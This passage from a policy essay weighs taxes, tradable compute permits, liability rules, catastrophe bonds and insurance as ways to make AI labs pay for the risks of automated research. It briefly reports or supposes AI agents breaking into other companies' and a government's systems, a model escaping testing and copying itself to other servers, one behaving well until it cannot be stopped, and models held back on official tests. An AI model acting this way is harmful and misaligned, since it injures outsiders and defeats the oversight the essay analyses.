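Assigning auditors would address METR's actual weakness, which is that it depends on labs to invite it. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. Random assignment would achieve little with only three candidates, some of which would have ties to a competing lab. Labs would also object that each new evaluator is another person who could leak their methods. A public body could reduce both problems by keeping a small, vetted list of evaluators and rotating them, as long as labs could not refuse the evaluator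 they were assigned.

Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI research. A chimney has a true level of emissions that a second engineer can measure, but METR's own staff looked at the same data and disagreed about how much Anthropic had accelerated. A second team could still reanalyse that data in secret, which would expose careless work even if it did not settle the question. It might also be possible to reward evaluators for accuracy if they had to predict something that could be checked later, such as the next model's test scores.

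The factories had a reason to clean up because the regulator could fine them or shut them down once it had an accurate reading. In most cases, a lab could continue as before even after receiving an equally accurate report.

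## Could a tax or tradable permits charge labs for the cost?

A government could make labs act on accurate measurements by charging them for the harm their research might cause. Governments already do this with pollution, by taxing emissions or issuing a limited number of tradable permits. Economists and politicians have proposed many taxes on AI, but most are meant to raise money, and few would apply to the AI that labs use for their own research.

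### A tax on automation, worked through

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) calculates a Pigouvian tax on automation. Its model concerns jobs across the economy, not AI research. Several identical firms can each save on wages by replacing some of their workers with AI. Laid-off workers then spend less. Because they were customers of the whole sector, each firm bears only its own share of the lost sales.

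Let *N* be the number of firms, *s* the saving from automating one job, and *ℓ* the sales that the sector loses as a result. The number *k* measures how quickly automation gets more expensive as a firm does more of it. A firm that considers only its own profit counts *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales:

share of jobs each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales:

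share that is best for the firms jointly = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

The right tax on each automated job is the loss that falls on the other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

Suppose there are four firms, with all amounts given as fractions of a wage. AI does a job for half the wage, so *s* is 0.5. Workers who lose their jobs recover half of their income elsewhere, and they used to spend 80% of their income in the sector, so *ℓ* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Let *k* be 1. Each firm considers only its own quarter of the lost sales, which is 0.1, and automates 40% of its jobs, although 10% would be best for all four. A tax equal to the other firms' share of the lost sales, 0.4 × ¾ = 0.3 per automated job, reduces automation to 10%.

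| Invented figures | Share of jobs automated | Change in each firm's profit, per original job |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40% | −0.04 |
| Tax of 0.3, government keeps the money | 10% | −0.025 |
| Tax of 0.3, government returns the money to the firms in equal shares | 10% | +0.005 |

The changes are relative to a world where nobody automates. Without the tax, the firms automate so much that they all lose money. They would be better off with the tax even if they never got back what they paid in tax.

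"Best" here refers only to the firms' profits. A government that also cared about workers' incomes would want less automation and a higher tax. The tax would also have to be higher if AI increased output, because firms would then automate partly to take sales from one another. But if workers who lost their jobs moved into better-paid ones, *ℓ* would be negative and the same formula would give a subsidy.

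A tax on profits would not change the firms' behaviour. If a firm keeps 70% of its profit, the level of automation that earns it the most before tax also earns it the most after tax. Taxing AI companies' profits could therefore raise a great deal of money without making any lab more careful.

A charge could discourage labs from racing in the same way. In the earlier two-lab game, each lab would do best to hold back if it were charged more than 30 for racing. A tax authority can use a firm's payroll and purchases to estimate how many jobs it has automated, but it is less obvious what the authority should count inside a lab.

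### What to tax

Tokens are the easiest thing to count because AI companies already bill for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing token sales at a percentage of the price. They would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging AI development.

A tax on the tokens that labs sell would not apply when a lab's agents write code for its next model, because the lab isn't selling those tokens. The tax would even give the lab a small reason to move chips from serving customers to doing research, since it would pay tax only on customers' tokens. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a token tax misses most of the work of developing models and might encourage other companies to build their own AI. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for companies that run freely available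 models on their own machines, and suggest that an international register of advanced chips could help to close it.

A tax on training compute would come closer to charging labs for the cost. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new, Mowshowitz favours taxing larger training runs at higher rates. If the charge grew with the square of the compute, a run ten times as large would incur a hundred times the tax. Large runs are hard to hide because they need large data centres.

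A tax could also be based on training data, but a tax on data alone would fall heavily on a genetics project with a huge dataset and a small, harmless model. Taxing the amount of data multiplied by the size of the model avoids this. A lab that trained a model a thousand times as large as a hospital's image classifier, on a thousand times as much data, would pay a million times as much tax. Training compute depends mainly on the same two quantities, so this is close to a tax on training compute.

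Neither version would charge for agents that write code or run experiments. The compute a lab uses for this internal work is the most direct measure of research automation, and at OpenAI that work's share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months. But only the lab can see what its chips are doing, so it could relabel research as product testing, or as safety work if the law exempted that.

A tax on all of a lab's compute, or on its chips or electricity, would remove the reason to relabel anything. An advantage of taxing electricity is that utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But the tax per unit would be the same whether the electricity runs a hospital's chatbot or an unsupervised agent working on the next model.

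A government could instead tax advances in capability, for example by charging for each point a lab gains on a benchmark index. This would target the speed of progress, however the lab achieved it. But it would also give labs a financial reason to score badly, and a lab could hold back a model's abilities on the official test. Faivre and Cen consider the related idea of lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies might learn to pass the test while doing little to reduce the underlying risk.

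### When the first lab does most of the harm

A carbon tax works well partly because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one. The harm from AI research may not add up this way. The first lab to develop a dangerous capability also shows everyone else that it is possible, while a lab that develops it a year later changes much less.

Suppose the first lab to train a new kind of model causes $10 billion of expected harm, and four labs that follow cause $1 billion each. If all five use the same amount of compute, a flat charge on compute that covers the full $14 billion costs each lab $2.8 billion. The leader pays for 28% of the expected harm it causes, while each follower pays 2.8 times the expected harm it causes.

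The charge could depend on how far a model surpasses the best existing one. Officials would need to keep that benchmark up to date, and each lab would have a reason to let a rival go first, which might suit a government that wanted slower progress. But charging only the leader would be wrong, because followers also cause harm. In the race models, a close follower makes the leader hurry. A follower can also do more damage than the leader if it lets anyone download a model comparable to one the leader kept private.

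The small number of labs also weakens the usual argument for a tax. Governments tax carbon because they cannot work out the best rule for each of millions of polluters. Only a handful of labs could be first to reach a new capability, so a government could examine what each one plans to do and require permission for the most dangerous plans.

### A price or a limit

If a government knew exactly what compute was worth to labs, it could hold them to 20 units of research compute with either a tax or a limit. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which policy does less damage when the government guesses wrong.

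Suppose the government thinks that the first unit is worth $100 million to the labs and each further unit is worth $1 million less than the one before. A tax of $80 million a unit should then lead them to use 20 units. But suppose the first unit is actually worth either $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability. Under the tax, the labs use no units if it is worth $80 million and 40 if it is worth $120 million. Under a limit of 20 units, they use 20 in both cases.

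The cost of these mistakes depends on how quickly the harm rises. In both rows of the table, the 20th unit causes $80 million of harm.

| How much more harm each unit does than the one before | Average loss from the tax, $ million | Average loss from the limit, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million (steep) | 640 | 40 |
| $0.25 million (gentle) | 10 | 160 |

The loss is the difference from what a fully informed government would achieve. When harm rises steeply, 40 units is a disaster and a guaranteed 20 is nearly right. When it rises gently, the government loses more by holding the labs to 20 units after compute has turned out to be very valuable. In general,

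average advantage of the tax = σ² × (*b* − *d*) ÷ 2*b*²

where *b* is how much the value of compute falls with each extra unit, *d* is how much the harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value. The limit is better whenever *d* is larger than *b*.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favour a tax or a limit, because a government that misjudges the harm will get either one equally wrong. But the economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this uncertainty does matter if the harm from an activity and its value tend to rise together. That seems likely for compute used in AI research. If models suddenly became much better at research, labs would want far more compute, and each unit would probably also become more dangerous. A limit would then stop labs from expanding their research at the worst time, but a tax set in advance would not.

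A tax therefore suits harms like the agent break-ins, which probably grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. A limit suits a catastrophe that becomes much more likely beyond some threshold, such as the point where acceleration sustains itself. But nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and a limit set above it would do little to prevent the catastrophe. Labs can also do more with the same compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the government would have to cut the permitted compute by two thirds every year just to hold capabilities constant.

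### Permits that labs could trade

Under a tradable permit scheme, the government limits the total use of a resource, and companies buy and sell the right to use part of it, which gives that right a price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a scheme for the compute that large AI companies use to serve consumers. The government would give out allowances each year, which companies could use, sell or save for later.

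Free allowances still discourage waste, because a company that uses one can no longer sell it. In the simplest version of Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company's use of compute is inversely proportional to the square root of compute's cost, including the price of an allowance. If an allowance costs as much as the compute it covers, the company uses 29% less compute than it would if it needed no allowance.

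Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would do little about automated research. They want to cut emissions and help small companies compete, and they exclude training because they fear that limiting it would damage research. An agent working on a lab's next model would need no allowance either, because it does not serve consumers. They would also hand out allowances in proportion to the compute each company already uses, so a company that expanded now would receive more later, which weakens the limit.

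The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a much broader scheme in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The participating countries cap their total production of computing power and robots, auction permits and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies must buy the permits before they build anything. A small group would still own the machines. Unlike Bornstein and Bedi's allowances, the permits would cover a chip however a lab used it, including for internal research. But production could still quadruple every year, so the scheme would slow growth without coming close to stopping it.

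If labs can trade permits for compute, reckless labs may outbid careful ones. Compute is more dangerous at a reckless lab, but a lab that underestimates the risk, or expects to win a race by ignoring it, may bid the most. Carbon permits don't have this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so it makes sense for permits to go to whoever will pay most. A government could limit how many compute permits one lab may hold, or sell permits only to labs that pass an audit, but it would then need good information about each lab, which a permit market was supposed to make unnecessary.

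### Money or restraint

A corrective tax is meant to reduce the activity it taxes, but most American proposals for taxing AI are meant to raise money, which works best if the activity continues. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate, as well as general tax reforms. Some are meant to discourage layoffs or speculative investment, or to make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours. None specifically targets training runs or the AI that labs use for research, though taxes on chips and electricity would affect both.

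Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressives' plans, from token taxes to an excise on data centres' energy, as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren wants larger data centres to pay more, so that families can recover some of the increase in their electricity bills. Taxing the labs' profits would raise nothing for now. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make losses and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

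| Proposal | Main aim | Would it charge for a lab's internal research? |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax (Irwin and colleagues) | Revenue | No |
| Energy tax on data centres (Warren) | Revenue and help with bills | Yes, along with everything else |
| Tax on automated jobs (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas) | Less automation | Only where it replaces the lab's own staff |
| Allowances for serving consumers (Bornstein and Bedi) | More efficient use of compute | No |
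| Tax on training runs (Mowshowitz) | Fewer very large models | Training, but not agents' coding |
| Permits for new compute and robots (AI Futures Project) | Slower growth, with a public dividend | Yes |

### The case against taxing compute

The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The economist Brian Albrecht quotes him in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) and replies that such a tax is about as bad as a tax can be. He relies on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that governments should generally tax what people consume, not what businesses use to produce it. Compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it makes them more expensive. He adds that data centres are capital, and that when capital can easily move elsewhere or replace workers, a tax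 on it ends up lowering wages.

*A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, also argues against a compute tax. It quotes a Brookings Institution study by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

This is a strong argument against taxing compute to raise money, but a weaker one against a corrective tax, because Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that production does no harm to outsiders. Taxing coal smoke, for example, can make sense even though businesses use coal to make other things. A charge on a lab's research would also not raise the cost of running an existing weather model, though it might delay a better one.

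Albrecht challenges the tax more directly by arguing that outsiders may gain from compute on balance. Chip makers learn by producing, which can make chips cheaper for everyone, and general-purpose technologies lead to further inventions that earn the original makers nothing. By Pigou's own rule, the government should then subsidise compute. Albrecht is sceptical of acting on this, because he thinks people can invoke externalities to justify almost anything. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, stresses the productivity growth at stake. Official projections put American productivity growth at only 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF expects AI to contribute much of the growth needed to close that gap.

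The evidence that chatbot users gain far more than they pay supports the critics here. Suppose each dollar of compute brings outsiders 30 cents of benefit and 20 cents of expected harm. If the government could set only one rate for all compute, it should subsidise it by 10 cents per dollar. But much of the benefit comes from people using AI, while some of the worst risks come from how labs develop it. A government could charge only for the riskiest research and leave customers' use untaxed, or even subsidise it. The critics' argument is a good reason to keep the tax narrow, although a narrow tax is harder to enforce.

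Albrecht doubts that anyone could write a workable definition of the computing to be taxed. A graphics chip can train a language model or draw a video game, and a phone computes when it corrects spelling. Companies could relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Taxing only companies with the largest data centres would spare phones and games, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies would reorganise themselves to stay below any threshold.

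Labs could also move abroad. Albrecht expects an American tax to push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states, and ITIF notes that AI companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centres. The United States would lose the investment while global progress hardly slowed. This objection is especially serious for catastrophic risk. Moving a data centre out of Virginia spares its neighbours the noise and the demand for power, but it doesn't protect them from an accident that threatens everyone.

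Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away so that companies have less reason to leave. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where the customers are, which a lab cannot avoid by moving its computers. A government could extend that idea to research by charging every lab that sells in its market for the research compute the lab uses anywhere in the world. The government would need reliable records from other countries, and it might face retaliation, as European countries did when the United States threatened tariffs over their digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure, and point out that the EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

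Mowshowitz criticised a proposal for a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model. He argued that because compute keeps getting cheaper, the tax would at best cause a short delay unless it made up most of the cost. It could even backfire, because a fixed charge per request encourages developers to train the most powerful model they can and get more out of each request.

A larger tax on research compute would delay labs for longer, though still not by much. Suppose it doubles the price of compute, so that a lab with a fixed budget can afford only half as much. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the lab makes up the difference in about seven and a half months. The true delay would probably be longer, because the lab would also have less compute for finding better algorithms. That is several times the six-week delay Anthropic announced for its next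 model, and if every lab paid the tax, none would fall behind its rivals because of it.

Some of the critics' other arguments apply only to taxes meant to raise revenue. Albrecht points out that compute is too small a part of the economy to fund a basic income. ITIF calculates that workers' share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and it has never fallen nearly that fast. Reason Foundation thinks it is too early to redesign the tax system for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Even if all three are right, a tax on dangerous research could still be worthwhile, because its purpose would be to change what labs do.

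The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how large the tax should be. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative. A tax doesn't have to be exact to help, though. In the layoff example, half of the right tax would still recover three quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much, because the first jobs a tax protects are those whose automation does the most damage. A tenth of the right tax would recover 19%, and a hundredth would recover 2%. A government that started from the lowest credible estimate would be unlikely to do much harm, but if the true risk were a hundred times greater, labs would carry on almost as before, and might feel entitled to because they had paid the tax.

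Even a tax too small to slow research could pay for oversight of it. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Faivre and Cen, about a seventh of what METR raised in commitments in six months. Congress can also pass a tax by a simple majority, while most other laws need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Tax authorities can demand and audit records, so with a small tax on research compute, officials could ask every lab for the kind of figures that METR saw only because Anthropic had invited it in.

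## Could liability and insurance make labs pay for the risk?

Officials setting a tax have to estimate the harm in advance, but under liability a lab pays only after an accident, when a court can measure the damage. In the earlier example of the skipped review, the right tax depended on the 0.1% chance of an accident and its $10 trillion cost. If the lab instead had to pay for any accident it caused, nobody outside it would need either figure beforehand. The lab would estimate the risk itself, and it knows more about its research than any official does.

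Liability makes labs pay for the harm they cause only if the victims survive to sue, can show which lab harmed them, and sue a lab that can pay. A lab worth $500 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay only a twentieth of it. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to charge labs for the rest.

### What victims can already claim

A lab can be liable without selling anything. As an article in Lawfare explains, American law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people they could foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. So Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI over the July break-in without being its customer.

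To win, Hugging Face would have had to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take a precaution a reasonable company would have taken. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this requirement a serious gap in the law (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*). He would hold labs strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which courts already impose strict liability.

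The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for automated research. Suppose a lab runs 30,000 agents, and each does an average of $1,000 of harm a year despite every reasonable precaution. The lab would pay nothing under negligence but $30 million a year under strict liability, which would give it a reason to shut down any agent whose work is worth less than the harm it does.

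Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld disagree with Weil. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of negligence. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health or other insurance, so strict liability would make companies insure the same injuries again and pass the expense on in their prices. This could cost the public more than the extra safety is worth. The argument is a good one when the victims are customers, but a lab's research agent could also harm others, such as a hospital it hacks, that may never have bought anything from the lab.

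Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that broad liability could halt software innovation. It also notes that the United States has waived liability for COVID vaccines and rocket launches. A waiver leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the cost of any harm, which may be justified when the activity benefits other people enough. But strict liability that covered only the internal research of a few labs would not affect the vast majority of software companies.

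Legislators have done little to settle whether labs must pay for the risk. In late November 2026, Rubenstein urged American states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted (*The Myth of Inevitability*, 2026). California's 2025 AI safety law limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). Dario Amodei's November proposals for federal law would keep labs liable even when they complied with new safety rules (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

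The European Commission withdrew its planned AI liability directive in 2025. The EU has extended its product liability law to software and AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But a model that a lab keeps for its own research probably doesn't count as a product under that law.

### Punitive damages for disasters no court could compensate

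Strict liability does not solve the problem of accidents too large for a lab to pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging for them in smaller cases. When a lab caused a modest accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would award the victims compensation and add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm the lab had risked. In the simplest version,

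punitive damages = expected harm the lab could never pay for ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose skipping the two-month review also adds a 10% chance of a break-in that does $50 million of damage. The expected catastrophe damage beyond what the lab could ever pay is $9.5 billion. Dividing that by the 10% chance of a break-in gives punitive damages of $95 billion, which the lab can pay because it is worth $500 billion. These damages raise the lab's expected cost of skipping the review by $9.5 billion, the same as under Pigou's charge, so it carries out the review.

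This works only if the smaller accidents are fairly common. If the break-in had a 1% chance, the award would have to be $950 billion. The lab could pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payment would be about $5 billion, little more than half of the $9.5 billion needed. A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no smaller accident, so courts would have no case in which to charge the lab.

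Labs might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Suppose precautions that reduce break-ins by 10% typically reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5%. A simple version of his rule would then halve the award, to $47.5 billion. If the cheapest precaution was to unplug a test machine from the internet, which does not change the model's goals, the court would award almost no punitive damages.

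The proposal requires someone to estimate the cost of a catastrophe before it happens, which gives up the main advantage of liability. A judge would at least have a real incident and the lab's internal records to work from, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. American courts would also need new law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 1,900 times the compensation.

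### Making other labs pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes drawing instead on the wealth of the whole industry. He bases this on the American system in which surviving insurers pay the customers of one that fails. A lab that caused a catastrophe would normally pay damages until it had nothing left, and the other leading labs would then pay the rest. Riskier labs would pay more, under a formula that might use their compute, the size of their models and their revenue from AI.

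Suppose lab A, worth $500 billion, causes $1.2 trillion of damage. Labs B and C split the remaining $700 billion 60/40, so B pays $420 billion and C pays $280 billion. The victims receive everything they are owed instead of the 42% that A could pay alone.

Lab A still can't lose more than $500 billion, so the plan has to work mainly by giving its rivals a reason to restrain it. Suppose there are five such labs, and one is about to skip the two-month review. Under the plan, a $10 trillion accident would ruin all five, so a 0.1% risk gives each of the other four an expected loss of $0.5 billion, or $2 billion in total. The lab that wants to skip would gain $1.5 billion after allowing for its own risk. Its rivals could therefore pay it $1.8 billion to do the review, and all five would be better off. Coase's bargain is possible among five companies, though it is hopeless among eight billion people.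 With only two rivals there would be no deal, because their combined expected loss of $1 billion is less than the lab would gain by skipping.

Friedman expects labs to agree on audits and safety practices rather than pay each other. He also thinks they would share safety research more freely, since a method that prevented a rival's accident would save money for the lab that developed it. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that liability alone gives labs little reason to share such research.

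Friedman focuses mostly on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else pays. Making the guilty lab pay first removes most of this hazard. He would consider asking the other labs to contribute, perhaps through loans, before the guilty lab went bankrupt, because less scrupulous owners might otherwise buy its models and hire its staff.

It is less clear that labs could supervise one another, since few would open their research to a competitor. A formula based on compute and revenue would charge a careful lab as much as a careless one of the same size. Under joint liability, every lab would also lose money if the victims won their case, so it would have a reason to keep quiet about a rival's accident. The five labs together are worth $2.5 trillion, which would cover only a quarter of a $10 trillion loss.

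### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes that would be too expensive for them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes the same for AI:

1. A lab sets up a separate company to sell bonds to investors such as hedge funds.
2. That company keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
3. The lab pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.
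4. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

The contract has to define what triggers a payment. It could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but might take years. It could pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources. That would be quicker, but the event might turn out to be harmless. It could also pay when AI losses across the industry reach a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which lab was at fault, but careful labs would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside as soon as a measurable event occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

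Investors in such bonds want several times their expected loss:

coupon = expected yearly loss × (1 + risk multiple)

With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10% to 14% of the money invested. Five labs each spending $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil hope for $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Each lab's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

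Outsiders could also infer from the price how dangerous a lab seems to people with money at stake. If one lab had to pay 14% and another 10%, investors would presumably consider the first more dangerous. If nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than labs or regulators had assumed.

However, a high coupon can have other causes. A coupon of 20% might mean that investors expected to lose 4% a year and wanted a multiple of 4, or that they expected to lose 2% and wanted a multiple of 9. They would have reason to want a high multiple, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. The price also wouldn't distinguish a $500 million accident from a $10 trillion one, since investors in a $500 million bond would lose everything in both. A regulator might be able to use the bonds to identify which labs are most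 likely to have a serious accident, but a $10 million bill would hardly affect a lab's decision whether to give up $2 billion.

### When insurance makes companies safer

An insurer's first effect is to make its customers less careful, because it pays for part of their losses. It can make up for this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Trout works out when these efforts outweigh the harm. Insurers do most good, on his account, when:

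- the company had too little reason to be careful in the first place;
- the accidents are rare and very large, and hurt strangers more than customers;
- one specialised insurer covers the whole industry, so that it can supervise each company closely and benefits from its own spending on safety research;
- the company is liable whether or not it was at fault, so that clever lawyers save the insurer little.

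Accidents during automated research fit the first two conditions well. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Meeting the other two conditions would take government help. He recommends that governments require insurance only for catastrophic accidents, forbid labs to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own.

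Nuclear power is the best precedent Trout (2026) gives in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. According to Trout, insurers with very little data had estimated by the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. This turned out to be roughly right, while the government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear liability system would transfer easily to AI. America has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. That objection is much weaker for accidents in automating AI research, because only a handful of labs do this work.

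Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurers had little data on attacks, because companies mostly kept them secret, and relied on questionnaires to judge customers' defences. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that improved its security saved little. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and some doubled or tripled their premiums.

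Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been missing, in case victims used the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff fear the same with AI, because a lab's insurer might find it cheaper to make negligence hard to prove than to prevent accidents. They would prefer governments to require labs to report incidents.

Trout accepts much of this history but replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require proven safeguards such as two-step logins. He adds that even crude premiums would discourage labs from doing too much dangerous research if they rose with the scale of the work. Such a premium would work much like a tax on research compute, set by an insurer that would lose money if the rate were too low.

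Trout is more persuasive about whether insurers could learn to price AI risk than about how much difference the price would make. Suppose the law required the lab in the example to carry $50 billion of cover. The insurer knows that skipping the review adds a 0.1% risk, so it raises the premium by 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. The lab still gains far more than that by skipping the review, so it pays the premium and skips it. The insurer has no reason to object, since it has charged for its expected loss and would not have to pay for the other $9.95 trillion of damage.

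Insurance on this scale would lead labs to take cheap precautions, such as properly isolating a test network, but not expensive ones. A mutual insurer might do better by requiring the same review of every lab. Part of the $2 billion that each lab gives up is business it would have taken from the others, so each would lose less if all of them were reviewed.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

So far, insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policies has offered clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general business liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will probably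 spread to policies that protect directors and professionals.

Many insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI from coverage but have not used that right. AIG, for example, has no current plans to use it, CSIS reports. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would send clients elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

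These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. The labs' main problem is that they can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Both labs have reportedly looked into insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout wants to forbid this arrangement because such an insurer is not independent of its owner.

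A lab that must pay for a $1 billion accident itself has a strong reason to prevent it, and insurance would weaken that reason, so a lack of insurance isn't always bad for safety. Compulsory insurance is useful mainly for losses that a lab could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. It also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) stress, because an insurer has no liability to price if no court would make the lab pay.

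### Accidents before anything is sold

Harm from automated research usually reaches outsiders before there is a product or a customer. The table applies each scheme to an unreleased model that breaks into another company's systems.

| Scheme | What someone has to prove | When the lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | That this lab's model did it, and that the lab was careless | After a settlement or judgment, perhaps years later |
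| Strict liability | That this lab's model did it | The same |
| Punitive damages | Liability, plus how likely a catastrophe was and whether the same precautions would have prevented it | The same |
| Shared residual liability | Liability, and that the lab can't pay | The guilty lab first, then its rivals |
| Catastrophe bond | That the event in the contract happened | Every year, through the coupon |
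| Compulsory insurance | Liability, before the insurer pays | Usually once a year, through the premium |

The company whose systems the model entered would have to bring the claim, and it could do so only if it found out. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after a journalist asked. The evaluator Transluce found agents trying to hack a Canadian government website and could not confidently say whose they were. The best evidence is in the lab's logs. Because Hugging Face did not sue, no court could order OpenAI to hand over its logs. A legal duty to report incidents and keep logs would help every scheme in the table.

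The victim's own insurance may not pay either. CSIS notes that some cyber policies may define a "user" as an employee or contractor, which could exclude a rogue agent. According to Bloomberg Law, some new AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so a lab with such a policy might not be covered if a research model escaped from a test.

Causation is even harder to prove when the damage appears late. Suppose an agent makes a subtle mistake in a training method, the lab uses the method for its next two models, and a year later the second one harms a bank's customers. The bank would have to trace the fault back through work that perhaps nobody at the lab understood. Under strict liability, the bank wouldn't have to show that a person should have caught the mistake, but it would still have to show that the mistake caused the loss.

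A lawsuit might end long after the managers who took the risk have left. Labs would pay premiums sooner, but a premium set once a year may still lag behind the risk. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so quickly in 2026 that an insurer who set a price in February would have been covering a very different operation by August. The insurer would need staff inside the lab and the right to change its terms during the year. The insurance requirement would also have to apply before a model is released. Weil's current proposal, which Harvard College (2026) summarised when announcing a talk, ties the amount of insurance to how dangerous a model's capabilities could be. A government could apply that rule to models a lab never sells.

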